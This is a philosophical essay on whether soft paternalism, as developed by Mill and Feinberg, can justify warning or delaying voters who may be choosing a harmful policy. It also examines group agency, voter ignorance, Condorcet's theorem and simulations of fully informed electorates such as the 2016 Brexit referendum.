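# Soft Paternalism Toward a People: Warning Voters Without Overriding Their Choice

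## What soft paternalism permits, and why it might apply to a people

Paternalism is interference with a person for his own good and without his consent. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic if its only justification is that the riders will be safer. Soft paternalism, a much narrower doctrine, lets others stop a person from harming himself only when his choice is ignorant, unfree or otherwise not properly his own, or briefly, while they find out whether this is so. Philosophers developed the doctrine for individuals and the state. It also bears on democracy, because an electorate can choose a policy that will harm the people who voted for it, and someone else, such as a court, a second chamber or a foreign government, may foresee the harm and be able to prevent it.

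The usual illustration of soft paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which imagines a man about to cross a bridge that the authorities have found to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, an officer or anyone else may seize him and turn him back. Mill thought this no real infringement of the man's liberty, since to be free is to do as one wishes, and the man does not wish to fall into the water. But when there is only a danger of harm and not a certainty, Mill held that only the traveller can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Others should then warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, or delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect.

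Many readers take the example to mean that the officer may hold the man only long enough to tell him about the bridge. Mill did not write this, but it is a fair extension of his thought. According to the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the man's ignorance justifies a temporary restriction, and his ignorance ends when the officer tells him. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the man speaks only Japanese, so the officer has to use force even to find out what he knows. If he knows about the bridge and wants to die, a soft paternalist must let him go on.

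### Feinberg's voluntariness standard

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned the example into a principle. Under this principle, the state may stop a person from harming himself only when the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when officials need to interfere briefly to find out whether it is. Feinberg stated the principle in *Legal Paternalism* (1971), reprinted it in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, and reworked the essay in 1986 for *Harm to Self*, the third volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*.

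These two branches need different justifications. Feinberg argued that to the extent a choice is not voluntary, it is as alien to the person as someone else's choice, so protecting him from it is no more an affront than protecting him from another man. The temporary check needs a separate defence because it also applies to people whose choices are voluntary. Feinberg's example is John Doe, whom a policeman sees about to chop off his own hand with an axe. The policeman may use force because there is a powerful presumption that nobody would do such a thing voluntarily. But Doe must be able to rebut that presumption before a tribunal. If the evidence shows that he is calm, competent and free and still wants to do it, the tribunal must release him and let him do it. The tribunal judges only whether his choice is voluntary, not whether it is wise. The stronger the presumption against him, the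 more elaborate the procedure and the stricter the standard of evidence.

In Feinberg's account, a person takes a risk fully voluntarily when he knows all the relevant facts and contingencies and is free of coercive pressure and compulsion. Misinformation, neurotic compulsion, excitement, drink, and immature or defective reasoning all make a choice less voluntary. At the other extreme, a man who sprinkles arsenic on his scrambled eggs, believing it is salt, has not chosen to eat arsenic at all. Feinberg admitted that most choices, harmful or not, fall somewhere between these extremes.

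Feinberg tested the standard on a hypothetical patient, Richard Roe, who asks his doctor for a drug that will injure him. If Roe denies that the drug is harmful, the state treats the question as a technical one and backs the doctor. It may stop Roe because he does not think he is taking a harmful substance. If Roe accepts the doctor's facts and says he wants the injury, his request is so odd that the state may presume some derangement or severe depression, but if an objective panel finds none, the state must let him have the drug. Feinberg was most troubled by the case in which Roe knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it. That may be a considered philosophy of life, and a state that declares it unsound takes on powers it will inevitably misuse. Feinberg applied the same reasoning to smoking. The state should confront smokers with the medical facts so constantly that nobody can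 avoid knowing them, and it might even use taxes to make the habit less attractive, but an outright ban would replace the smoker's judgment of what is worthwhile with the state's.

These verdicts rest on a distinction between voluntary and reasonable choices. To judge whether a risk is reasonable, Feinberg said, we have to weigh the probability and gravity of the harm against the probability and value of the goal, and ask whether there is a safer route to the goal. Outsiders can often estimate most of this better than the person taking the risk, but they are badly placed to judge how much the goal is worth to him. A coronary patient who risks a fatal heart attack by continuing a career he cares about may be entirely reasonable, and even if he is not, his choice can still be voluntary.

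### Hard paternalism and nudging

A hard paternalist would sometimes keep the traveller off the bridge even after he has heard and understood the warning. In Feinberg's definition, hard paternalists accept as a reason for criminal law that it protects competent adults, against their will, from the consequences of their fully voluntary choices. Richard Arneson defends that position in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005). He considers a law that makes hikers wear bright red in the hunting season, and supposes that its only justification is the hikers' own good. All of them know the danger and carry insurance, and the hunters would not be distressed by an accident. Arneson still thinks the law obviously sensible, but the example gives readers who do not share that intuition little reason to change their minds. His argument about distribution is stronger. People who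 choose badly gain the most from paternalistic rules and tend to be worse off already, so a principle that protects every sufficiently voluntary choice favours people who choose well.

Writers use these terms differently. Feinberg called the same thing "strong" paternalism in his early essay and "hard" paternalism in his later book, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "weak" and "strong" to distinguish correcting only a person's means from also correcting their ends. Grill (2012) points out in *Paternalism* that economists often call paternalism soft simply because the interference is mild, which is how nudging came to share the name. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, define a nudge as any feature of the way a choice is presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing the economic incentives. A cafeteria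 manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging, and so is an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out.

A soft paternalist will use force to keep a traveller off an unsafe bridge only if the traveller does not know about the danger. A nudger forces no one, but may lay out the approach so that most people drift towards another road, including people who knew the risk and would have taken it.

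Warnings are hard to classify in this scheme. Sunstein counts them as nudges, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with any smoker's liberty, so it is not paternalism on the ordinary definition. Mill likewise thought the law could require labels on poisons without infringing the buyer's liberty, because the buyer cannot wish not to know what he is buying. But patients are more likely to accept an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die, and a doctor who picks the wording to get the answer he wants is doing more than informing them. On all of these views, an honest warning needs no special justification, but they disagree about what may be done after it is given.

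### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

The standard objection to soft paternalism is that it permits too much. Hardly anyone knows all the consequences and is perfectly calm when they marry, borrow money or vote. If only fully voluntary choices were protected, the state could interfere with almost any harmful choice and call the interference soft. Grill raises a version of this objection to Mill's own reasoning about the bridge, arguing that if others may presume a person would agree to restraint whenever he fails to foresee the full consequences of his act, they may do much more than Mill would have accepted.

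Feinberg replied by dropping the demand for full voluntariness. A choice has to be voluntary enough, and in Arneson's summary of *Harm to Self*, how much is enough depends on the magnitude and irreversibility of the harm that the person risks. Szerletics, in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, adds the degree of risk and reports that Feinberg himself described the standard as a sliding scale. So nobody may stop a man from buying a bad car on a whim, but the same whim is not voluntary enough if he wants to jump off a roof. Grill gives the example that we may require a higher degree of voluntariness before letting someone give up his life than before letting him give blood.

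This answers the objection for small and reversible harms but strengthens it for grave and irreversible ones. Grill notes that the requirement for giving up one's life may be so strict that in practice we can never be sure anyone has met it. A soft paternalist who sets the bar that high will prevent exactly what a hard paternalist would, and will only describe it differently. Szerletics doubts that anyone can set the threshold objectively. Feinberg's safeguard is that the tribunal must examine Doe's state of mind, not the merits of losing a hand. Grill draws the line in much the same place. He argues that people who class an act as involuntary purely because its results are bad, whatever they learn about the agent, are imposing their own standards of reasonableness on him. That seems right, but the rule relies on officials being honest, and the sliding scale leaves dishonest or anxious ones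 ample room to impose their own standards.

Political decisions often fall where the scale is strictest. Secession or a new constitution affects millions of people and is very hard to undo. If Feinberg's reply carries over, voters would have to meet a higher standard of knowledge when deciding what matters most to them.

### From one traveller to an electorate

Whether soft paternalism can apply to a people depends on what sort of claim a people has to decide for itself. Here, a people means the members of a political community as a group that makes decisions together, and collective self-determination means their control over their own laws and institutions. Mill thought individual liberty implies that any number of people are free to regulate, by mutual agreement, matters that concern them jointly and nobody else. He saw no difficulty in this as long as none of them changed their mind.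 In a referendum, however, the losing side never agreed. If the result is harmful, other people have harmed the outvoted, so stepping in purely on their behalf is preventing harm to others, which is not paternalism of any kind. The question of paternalism concerns the harm the majority is about to do to itself.

In a note to the 1971 essay, Feinberg compared what Mill called a person's sovereignty over himself to Britain's sovereignty over its territory, and said it included an absolute right "to be wrong". Arneson uses the comparison against him, observing that a nation's sovereignty includes the right to mismanage its affairs and base its policies on delusions, provided that it does not violate other nations' rights or break its treaties. Nobody would say that the United States had respected Mexican self-determination if it sent troops into Mexico to stop the government from adopting an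 internal policy based on demonstrably false claims. If sovereignty works this way, a people's ignorant choices have a protection that Feinberg denied to the ignorant traveller.

Arneson used this point to suggest that persons, too, may have a right to act on their mistakes. Applied to peoples, it is a stronger objection to foreign invasion than to many other kinds of interference. There are many reasons to object to an invasion besides the insult to the voters' judgment, and few of them apply to a domestic body that delays a law for three months while the public looks at an estimate of its cost. The people may even have set up that body themselves. Odysseus told his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when he later begged for release. Grill reports that philosophers either deny that the sailors acted paternalistically or treat the episode as a special case, paternalism towards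 oneself. A constitutional delay that voters once approved seems closer to what the sailors did than to a foreign invasion.

If voters are about to choose a policy that will harm them, Mill's text would usually permit only a warning. There is nearly always time to warn voters, and the harm from a policy is nearly always predicted rather than certain, so neither of his conditions for seizing the traveller is met. Feinberg's formula would permit more, at least if a whole people can choose involuntarily, which is disputed. It would allow a pause to find out whether the voters know what they are choosing and perhaps further intervention if they do not.

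## Whether a people can choose involuntarily

Feinberg wrote his rule for one person at a time. Anyone who wants to apply it to an electorate needs an argument along these lines:

1. A people makes choices, as a person does.
2. A people's choices can be more or less voluntary.
3. Whether others may stop a self-harming choice depends on how voluntary it is, whoever makes it.

If these premises hold, Feinberg's rule covers a people's choices as well as a person's. Each premise has critics, though few of them were writing about voters.

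### Whether a people makes choices

In *All Foundings Are Forced*, Arthur Applbaum (2012) argues that a group can act in its own right. On his account, an agent must be able to respond to reasons, endorsing some and rejecting others; to choose; and to behave in line with its reasons and choices. None of these capacities requires a brain, and Applbaum rejects the idea of group minds. A group has the capacities when those of its members fit together in the right way. Otherwise, in an image he takes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, the group is like a bag of mice, which moves but does not act. A legitimate election is an action of the group, while an opinion poll only adds up preferences.

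People can form a group agent by meshing their plans, as the players in a string quartet do, by authorising someone to represent them, or by following a procedure. Applbaum suggests that an electorate is a group agent because it follows a procedure. He also thinks that people can belong to a group agent without consenting. The residents of a besieged town belong to its common defence because they want to survive and cannot survive alone, and he considers membership of an electorate the same sort of practical necessity.

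Lampert (2021) objects that a formal group agent must be a "wanton", Harry Frankfurt's term for a creature that acts on its desires without caring which of them it acts on. If that is true of electorates, soft paternalism loses much of its justification. Feinberg protected risky choices partly out of respect for the chooser's considered view of what is worthwhile, and a wanton has no such view. But peoples do seem to reflect on their own desires. A country that entrenches free speech in its constitution, for example, has decided in advance not to act on some of its later desires.

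It is harder to say which act is the people's own. According to David Lefkowitz's review of Applbaum's book *Legitimacy* (2019), Applbaum holds that citizens need an equal say in who governs them, but not necessarily any say in particular laws, and he considers it an illusion that a people rules itself by majority votes on policy. If so, a parliament that overturns a referendum may speak for the people at least as well as the majority who voted in it. So the premise that a people makes choices is plausible for any country with working institutions, but it does not establish that the popular vote is the choice that needs protection.

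### What could make a people's choice involuntary

Of the conditions that make a choice involuntary, coercion is the easiest to apply to peoples as well as persons. McMahan (1996), in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, points out that during the Cold War the Czechs and the Poles each had their own state but were not self-determining in any robust sense, because the Soviet Union effectively controlled them. Few would say that these peoples chose what their states did under orders from Moscow.

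Incompetence is more controversial. In *Forcing a People to Be Free* (2005), which *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published in 2007, Applbaum considered one of the stated justifications for the Iraq war, freeing the Iraqi people from tyranny. He argued that a people whose members are all competent can still be incompetent as a group, and that paternalism toward the people may then be justified even though paternalism toward its members is not. People living under a tyrant, for example, can weigh reasons and run their own lives, but they lack any procedure or representative that turns their judgments into a decision of the whole people.

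Lefkowitz identifies two premises behind this conclusion. The first is that outsiders can treat a political group paternalistically without treating its members that way. The second is that this is permissible, all else being equal, if the group's capacity for agency is underdeveloped or the group is not a genuine agent at all. A government may regularly ignore its members' reasons, choose without regard to them, or fail to carry out its own decisions. On this view, outsiders who correct such failings do nothing worse than adults who correct similar failings in a young child.

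When there is no group agent, the word "paternalism" fits badly, because there is nobody at the group level to treat paternalistically. Applbaum argues that in this case intervention cannot violate a people's self-government, if the people only becomes able to govern itself through the intervention. That may be right, but it is a different justification from the one for holding back Mill's traveller, who already exists and already wants not to fall.

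The comparison with children also hardly applies to an ordinary referendum. Mill's traveller is a competent adult who lacks one fact. A democracy with a free press and working courts that votes for a ruinous tariff because of a bad forecast has weighed reasons, chosen and acted. It is therefore competent by Applbaum's criteria, and his argument doesn't justify anyone in stopping it. Deception by officials might be an exception. Lefkowitz reports Applbaum's view that when executive officials lie to legislators or judges about how they are using their powers, they undermine the government's capacity to act as a unified agent. The same reasoning could apply to a government that deceives voters before a referendum, because the deception misleads individuals and also damages the process by which the people weighs its reasons.

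Applbaum admits that he has no precise criteria for telling a free group from an impaired one. He classes the Libyan demonstrators of 2011 as impaired because, although they coordinated when to stand firm and when to retreat, they could not mesh their plans as a quartet does. By that measure, many electorates might look impaired too. Applbaum answers the worry that his view permits endless regime change by arguing that the criteria for starting an intervention differ from those for ending one. That limits how long outsiders may stay, but an eager intervener could still exploit the vague criteria for going in.

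### A majority that is right on every fact

Ignorance is the defect that matters most for soft paternalism, and it is the hardest to ascribe to a group. Applbaum illustrates the difficulty with three Libyan ministers deciding whether to try Muammar Qaddafi in his absence. They will hold a trial only if they have jurisdiction, their allies support it and Qaddafi's loyalists stay peaceful. Each minister doubts that a different one of these conditions is met, so all three oppose a trial, even though for each condition, two of the three believe it is met.

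The same pattern can arise in a referendum. Suppose a town votes on a flood barrier that is worth building only if the river will flood, the barrier would hold and the town can afford it. All three are true. The voters form three equal blocs, and each bloc is wrong about one of them.

| | Will the river flood? | Would the barrier hold? | Can the town afford it? | Vote on the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
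| Bloc A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bloc C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

On each of the three factual questions, voters favor the right answer by two to one, yet the town unanimously rejects the barrier. Nobody who had all three answers right would have rejected it, so every voter relied on at least one mistake. A pollster who tested the town's knowledge would still find no question that most voters got wrong. The town was therefore informed if judged by the majority's answer to each question, but not if judged by each voter's beliefs. Feinberg's rule does not settle which standard to use, because it was made for individuals. Anyone testing whether a collective decision is informed has to choose a standard first.

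The town could instead vote on the three questions separately and build the barrier if all of them passed. It would then build a barrier that every voter opposed, and it would be right to. Applbaum's council decides this way, so the trial goes ahead even though all three ministers judge that it shouldn't. Applbaum thinks this result, which some people will find irrational, confirms that the group is an agent, because a rational procedure has produced a judgment that none of its members holds. He gets the same result from a division of labour in which each minister settles only the question in his own field. Each answers yes to that question but would have answered no to the other two, so the trial goes ahead even though two of the three ministers reject each condition.

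Applbaum draws on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who showed in 2002 that the difficulty is general. Under a few mild conditions, no method of combining people's judgments one proposition at a time can guarantee a consistent set of group judgments. A group therefore has to choose between voting on the reasons and voting on the result, and in most referendums people vote only on the result. This matters for soft paternalism because Feinberg's treatment of Richard Roe, the patient who asks for a harmful drug, depends on asking Roe what he believes about the drug. An electorate that has voted only yes or no has given no reasons as a group. Its members have different reasons, and the ballot does not record them.

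### Paternalism toward particular people

These difficulties disappear if paternalism is only ever directed at individuals. Grill (2018) analyses it this way in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*. He uses "group" to mean any collection of more than one person, and counts an action as paternalistic toward a member if it interferes with that member for their own good and against their will. The same action can therefore be paternalistic toward some people and not toward others. Feinberg had considered this approach and dismissed it because he thought it complicated the concept unnecessarily.

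Suppose that 55 of 100 voters approve a policy that will be very expensive for all 100. Fifteen of the 55 know about the expense and accept it, while the other 40 have never heard of it. A court then annuls the vote to spare the voters the expense. On Grill's approach, the court is a soft paternalist toward the 40, a hard paternalist toward the 15, and not a paternalist toward those of the 45 opponents who welcome the ruling. Grill says we could stop at these separate classifications or look for a rule that classifies the action as a whole, but he does not supply one. A soft paternalist needs such a rule, because the court cannot annul the 40 uninformed votes and let the other 15 take effect.

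Grill adds that interfering with a person is paternalistic only if he benefits from the interference with himself, and not just from the interference with others. He imagines three people, each of whom wants to punch one of the others and is the target of the third. Someone who separates them protects all three, but this is not paternalism, because each is protected by the restraint of somebody else. Stopping two brawlers who want to fight each other is paternalism, because each wants the fight, risk included, and is stopped for his own good.

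Grill does not discuss elections, but voters who back a harmful policy have something in common with both the punchers and the brawlers. One ballot hardly ever decides the result, so annulling the vote protects each supporter almost entirely from the other supporters' votes rather than their own, just as separating the punchers protects them from each other. Like the brawlers, though, the supporters all want the same thing to happen. This likeness to the brawlers is closest in a vote for national independence, because many people who vote for independence want to run their own risks. Grill counts it as paternalism to protect people who are committed to self-reliance and object to being protected, since the risk is part of what they want. The likeness is much weaker when people vote for a tax cut without knowing that it will close their hospital.

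None of this refutes Applbaum. Grill says it seems to him that if groups can be agents and patients in their own right, they can also be targets of paternalism, but he leaves that question aside. His analysis lets a soft paternalist say a good deal about an electorate without assuming that it is an agent, but it cannot provide a single verdict on whether the people chose voluntarily.

### When most people welcome the restriction

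On what Grill calls the willing majority view, a measure that restricts and benefits everyone in a group is not paternalistic if most of them consent to it and its purpose is to benefit those who consent. The measure may still be unfair to the rest. Grill finds the view in Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), in a 1983 essay by Gerald Dworkin and in Feinberg's *Harm to Self*. Arneson's example was duelling. A man who would feel bound to accept a challenge may still prefer a law that prevents him from being challenged. Dworkin's example was adding fluoride to drinking water, which a minority usually resists.

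If the view is correct, a waiting period that most voters approved in advance is not paternalistic, even when it later delays a law they want, provided they still accept the rule. The view as stated does not settle whether annulling a referendum against the majority's wishes is paternalistic. Grill considers extending the view so that an action is paternalistic if it is paternalistic toward most of the people it affects, but objects that a 50% cut-off looks arbitrary. The cut-off looks even more arbitrary in politics, where the winning side is often a minority of the people once we count children and those who did not vote.

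Grill also objects that a head count ignores how much is at stake for each person. A majority might welcome a ban on a rare and dangerous drug they were never likely to come across, because it reduces an already tiny risk. A minority at high risk of abusing the drug might oppose the ban, although it would do them a great deal of good. The ban would plainly impose prudence on the minority, but it would not count as paternalistic on the willing majority view.

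Motives also complicate the count, because people may support a restriction for somebody else's good, and a majority that consents for this reason is using its consent to paternalise the minority. Grill's earlier article, *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* (2009), shows that excluding such support does not work either, because adding supporters can then end a group's consent. Suppose a group consents to a gambling ban when at least 70% of its members support it for their own sake. Of 24 members, 20 are addicts who want the ban for themselves, two hardly gamble and support it for the addicts' sake, and two love gambling and oppose it. The group consents, with 83%. If five more altruistic supporters join, the figure falls to 20 out of 29, or 69%, and the group no longer consents. If four more opponents had joined instead, the figure would have been 20 out of 28, or 71%, and the group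 would still have consented.

Grill also considers more elaborate rules, which discount altruistic consent or weigh costs and benefits, but does not settle on one. This is discouraging for soft paternalism, because a voluntariness standard for peoples would have to combine knowledge, freedom and competence across millions of people, and philosophers do not yet agree on how to combine even simple yes-or-no answers.

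### The outvoted, and the missing guardian

The argument from persons to peoples also assumes that when a people chooses badly, it harms itself. McMahan thinks this is often false. An individual's right to self-determination is limited mostly to choices that chiefly affect that individual, and McMahan sees no reason why a people's right should be wider. When a government wrongly harms some of its citizens, he thinks it is absurd to describe this as a single unit harming itself, because doing so takes "the fiction of a collective self too literally". A majority that votes to take away a minority's pensions, for example, is harming other people, so it cannot defend the vote by claiming a right to make its own mistakes.

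McMahan also asks how far a population forms a collective "self". He imagines two communities, the Alphas and the Betas, fighting for control of the territory they share. Each may have a strong claim to govern itself, but the combined population has a much weaker one, since its members share neither an identity nor a wish to live together. Applbaum's test for a group agent is whether people's capacities for reasoning and choosing work together, while McMahan's test for a collective self is closer to whether they want a common life. A deeply divided country with an excellent electoral system could pass Applbaum's test and fail McMahan's. McMahan says the members of a country that passes both have a right to shape their collective future as they see fit, and he does not make that right depend on how well informed they are.

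Even in a united country where the harm falls on everyone equally, the outvoted have not consented to it. Applbaum argues that counting a person's preference does not by itself bind him to the outcome. If your neighbours announce that every house on the street will be painted the colour most of them prefer, and they record your vote for blue, you are not responsible for the yellow paint. He holds that citizens belong to their political group anyway, through practical necessity, but that explains why the result applies to them, not how they could have consented to what they voted against. Grill's *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* draws a similar line between consent and democratic decision-making, noting that nobody thinks a vote among patients could authorise the treatment of one who refuses. Feinberg would let the informed traveller cross the bridge because the risk was his own and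 he had accepted it, but an informed majority also imposes the risk on the outvoted, who have not accepted it.

There is also nobody well placed to judge whether a people is competent. John Doe, who is about to cut off his hand, goes before a tribunal whose members will not be affected by their decision. A people has no such tribunal. Foreign governments are outsiders, but they have their own interests, and McMahan observes that most actual military interventions serve only the intervening state. He defines intervention as coercion, compulsion or manipulation from outside, so a foreign government that merely publishes an honest forecast is not intervening. Applbaum's comparison with children obscures the lack of a suitable judge, because children have adults to look after them, while a people has only other peoples, some of them no more competent than it is. Even if a better-informed outsider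 could be found, its superior knowledge might not give it authority.

Domestic judges avoid the charge of foreign control, which McMahan considers the main thing self-determination rules out. Lefkowitz reports that Applbaum would allow strong judicial review where it best protects the people's standing as a free group agent. But the judges are also citizens who probably voted and will have to live with the policy if they let it stand, so they have a personal stake in whether the voters turn out to be competent.

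## When a collective decision counts as informed

Whether the town that rejected its flood barrier was informed depends on the standard used, so a soft paternalist has to choose a standard before judging any vote. No real electorate would meet the simplest one, which requires every voter to know the relevant facts.

### Why most voters know little

Hardly any political scientists doubt that voter ignorance is widespread, though they disagree about how much it affects elections. According to *As We Like It* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, 2023), only 26% of respondents in a 2017 survey for the British Election Study answered all six questions about politics correctly. Questions of this kind ask, for instance, which office a named person holds or what a party stands for. Voters do not seem to know more about local politics. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, cites research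 that found people in Philadelphia and Finland knew about as much about local politics as about national politics, and people in Florida knew less.

Few of these questions concern particular policies, but researchers use them because people who know a lot about one part of politics tend to know a lot about the rest. Researchers can therefore use the answers to judge fairly well who follows politics, but not whether a given voter knew what a given proposal would do.

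The usual explanation for voter ignorance, given by the economist Anthony Downs in 1957, is that learning about policy takes time and one vote almost never decides the result. Suppose a voter would gain £1,000 if the better side won, and has a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote. Finding out which side is better is then worth at most a tenth of a penny to him. He would do better to spend the evening comparing energy suppliers, because he alone decides which one he gets. But if a million people would each gain £1,000 and he cares about all of them, the same chance is worth £1,000 to him. Ignorance is therefore easier to excuse in selfish voters than in public-spirited ones.

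Some voters ignore the campaign because, as Downs argues, one vote is unlikely to change the result. Such a voter has chosen not to find out about the policy, unlike Mill's traveller, who simply does not know that the bridge is unsafe. But this choice does not show that the voter has accepted the policy's risks, since his own vote barely affects them.

### Counting the voters who know

Imagine a province of a million voters that holds a referendum on abolishing a property tax. The tax pays for the hospital on the coast, which will close without it, and nobody who has looked at the budget disputes this. Half the voters live on the coast and use that hospital, while the other half live inland and have their own. Everyone votes, and 54% vote to abolish the tax.

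| | Voters | Know the hospital will close | Vote to abolish, among those who know | Vote to abolish, among those who do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 500,000 | 50% | 34% | 42% |
| Inland | 500,000 | 10% | 70% | 70% |

The most direct test is to count the voters who know the key facts. Only 300,000 of the million voters know about the hospital, so the province fails if the test requires a majority, or any share above 30%, to know.

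Somebody has to decide which facts are key. Somin suggests in *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* that supporting or opposing a policy is not in itself evidence of ignorance when well-informed people clearly disagree about what it will do. By that standard, the closure of the hospital would count as a key fact, but a disputed claim that lower taxes will attract employers would not. This prevents whoever chooses the key facts from judging voters uninformed merely because they disagree with him.

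The greater weakness of a headcount is that it does not show whether the missing knowledge would have changed the vote. Inland voters support abolition at the same rate whether or not they know about the hospital. If the courts annulled every vote in which most people had missed an important fact, they would overturn most results, including many that full knowledge would not have changed.

### Dahl's criterion of enlightened understanding

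The procedural test is whether citizens had adequate and equal opportunities to find out, in the time available, which choice would serve them best. It comes from the American political theorist Robert Dahl, who called this requirement "enlightened understanding" and made it one of his criteria for a democratic process.

Suppose that a month before the referendum, the province posted every household a leaflet with the hospital's closure on its first page, and the public broadcaster held a debate about it. The vote passes the procedural test, even though 70% of voters never took in the news. If the province had left the closure out of the leaflet, the vote would fail the test, even if many people had worked out the truth for themselves. A court can apply the test because it concerns conduct and documents. In 2019, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court annulled a national vote after the government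 gave wrong figures. Governments can also prepare for the test, for example by asking a panel of citizens to study a measure and brief other voters.

For a soft paternalist, though, an opportunity to learn is a poor substitute for knowledge. The officer at the bridge has not done enough if he puts up a notice that the traveller walks past. Feinberg wanted the dangers of smoking to be impossible to miss, which requires much more of the state than providing an opportunity to learn. Equality is also a demanding condition, since a nurse who works nights has less opportunity to study a leaflet than a retired accountant who receives the same one.

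### Condorcet's theorem, and how it fails

Under the aggregation test, a collective decision counts as informed if we can rely on the electorate as a whole to get the answer right, even when we could not rely on most of its members. The main reason for optimism is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a question has one right answer, that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of finding it, and that voters make their mistakes independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time in an electorate of 1,001 and about 98% of the time in an electorate of 10,001.

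Larger electorates do better because the right answer's average lead grows faster than the effect of chance. With 1,001 voters, the right answer leads by 20 votes on average, but chance typically moves the lead by about 32 votes in either direction, so the wrong answer often wins. With 10,001 voters, the average lead is 200 votes, and chance typically moves it by only about 100.

A majority can choose correctly even if most voters know nothing about the question. If 10% know the right answer and the other 90% in effect toss a coin, the right answer gets about 55% of the vote and is practically certain to win in a large electorate. But this depends on the uninformed voters splitting about evenly. If each of them chooses correctly with probability *q*, the right answer's expected share is 0.1 + 0.9*q*, which is more than half only if *q* is above about 44.4%. If their chance of choosing wrongly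 is above about 55.6%, the majority will probably err, and a larger electorate makes the error more likely. At 56%, an electorate of 10,001 is right only about a fifth of the time, and an electorate of a million almost never.

Independence is just as easily lost. Suppose that 11,000 voters read eleven newspapers, a thousand readers each, and everyone votes as his newspaper recommends. If each newspaper is right 51% of the time, the majority is right only about 53% of the time, because the electorate has only eleven independent judgments. A misleading advertisement or a bad official forecast can do even more damage, because it pushes many people in the same direction at once. The majority is more likely to be right if uninformed people stay at home. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1996 that a poorly informed voter may rationally abstain, even when voting is no burden,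 to leave the decision to people who know more.

We cannot use the theorem to judge the imagined province's vote, because its voters do not face a question with one right answer. Among those who know about the hospital, 34% of coastal voters and 70% of inland voters want to abolish the tax, and the difference comes from where they live and which hospital they use. Some philosophers think a vote should express a belief about the common good, and on that view there may be one right answer for the whole province. Even then, we would need to know that answer to check whether the majority had chosen it.

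### Simulating an informed electorate

The counterfactual test is whether the result would have been different if voters had been correctly informed. Of the four tests, it is closest to the reasoning behind soft paternalism, since the traveller's ignorance justifies holding him only because he would turn back if he knew. It also matches a common account of people's interests. Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, lists Dahl among several writers who identify a person's interests with the preferences he would have if fully informed. For the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, full information included even what people would learn by living through the consequences of each choice, which no campaign could teach them.

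The better way to apply the test in the province is to compare informed voters, meaning those who know about the hospital, with uninformed voters who are otherwise alike. If all coastal voters voted as informed coastal voters do, 170,000 of them would support abolition. If all inland voters voted as informed inland voters do, 350,000 of them would. Abolition would still win, with 52%, so the referendum passes the counterfactual test. Looking only at the informed voters would suggest that an informed province would have kept the tax, since just 40% of them voted for abolition. But five in six of them live on the coast, so they are a poor guide to how everyone else would vote if informed.

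Political scientists do the same with real surveys and many more characteristics. They give each respondent a knowledge score, then fit a statistical model that predicts the person's vote from that score and from age, income, education and so on. They then raise everyone's score to the maximum, leave everything else unchanged, and predict the votes again. They call the gap between the predicted and the actual result an information effect.

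The American political scientist Larry Bartels applied this approach in a 1996 study of the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. In *How smart is the American voter?*, he writes that the study aimed to assess how closely voters' choices matched the ones they would have made if fully informed. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that incumbents did almost five percentage points better than they would have done with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better, but no election would have had a different winner. In similar work, André Blais and colleagues found that the outcome would likely have changed in one of six Canadian elections, and Henrik Oscarsson found the same for two of six Swedish elections.

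Opinions on policy seem to move further than votes. Althaus found that correcting for ignorance shifted the public's overall answer to a survey question by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Individuals' answers shifted by an average of 12.8 points, but many of these changes cancelled out. The correction changed the collective preference on nearly half of the questions about how government should operate. The informed public was more conservative on some issues and less so on others, so the method does not simply favour one side. Martin Gilens (2001) studied facts about particular policies instead of general knowledge, and found that giving these facts to survey respondents changed their attitudes. Other experimenters, including James Kuklinski and colleagues, have had less success changing minds this way.

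The most recent simulation of a major vote is of the 2016 British referendum, in which 51.9% voted to leave the European Union. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen used the 2017 survey mentioned above to estimate how people would have voted if everyone had been as knowledgeable as the 26% who answered all six questions correctly. Support for Leave fell to 42.2% in a model that held party loyalty constant and to 41.3% in one that did not. Either shift would have reversed the result, and both are about three times the size of the effects earlier researchers typically found in elections.

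An earlier analysis of the same survey found much smaller effects. In Ahlstrom-Vij's three models, full information raised support for Remain by between 2.5 and 6.3 percentage points. Part of the gap may arise because the earlier analysis measured the shift from respondents' reported votes, which were slightly more favourable to Remain than the country's. Remain still wins in all five models. This is some evidence that ignorance helped Leave, but the estimates range from 2.5 to 10.6 points, so they are a weak basis for deciding how the country would have voted with full information.

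### What the simulations may be measuring

The six questions tested general political knowledge, not understanding of trade agreements or the Irish border, and people who have that knowledge differ from others in ways that a survey may not record. Panish (2025), in *Informed or Overwhelmed?*, argues that past research has failed to separate the effects of information from those of cognitive ability. He finds that among people with low ability, those who consume more political information have less stable and less consistent opinions, especially on technical issues. If he is right, a simulation that raises everyone's score may show how people would vote if they absorbed information more quickly, rather than if someone told them the facts. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* does not use a knowledge quiz.

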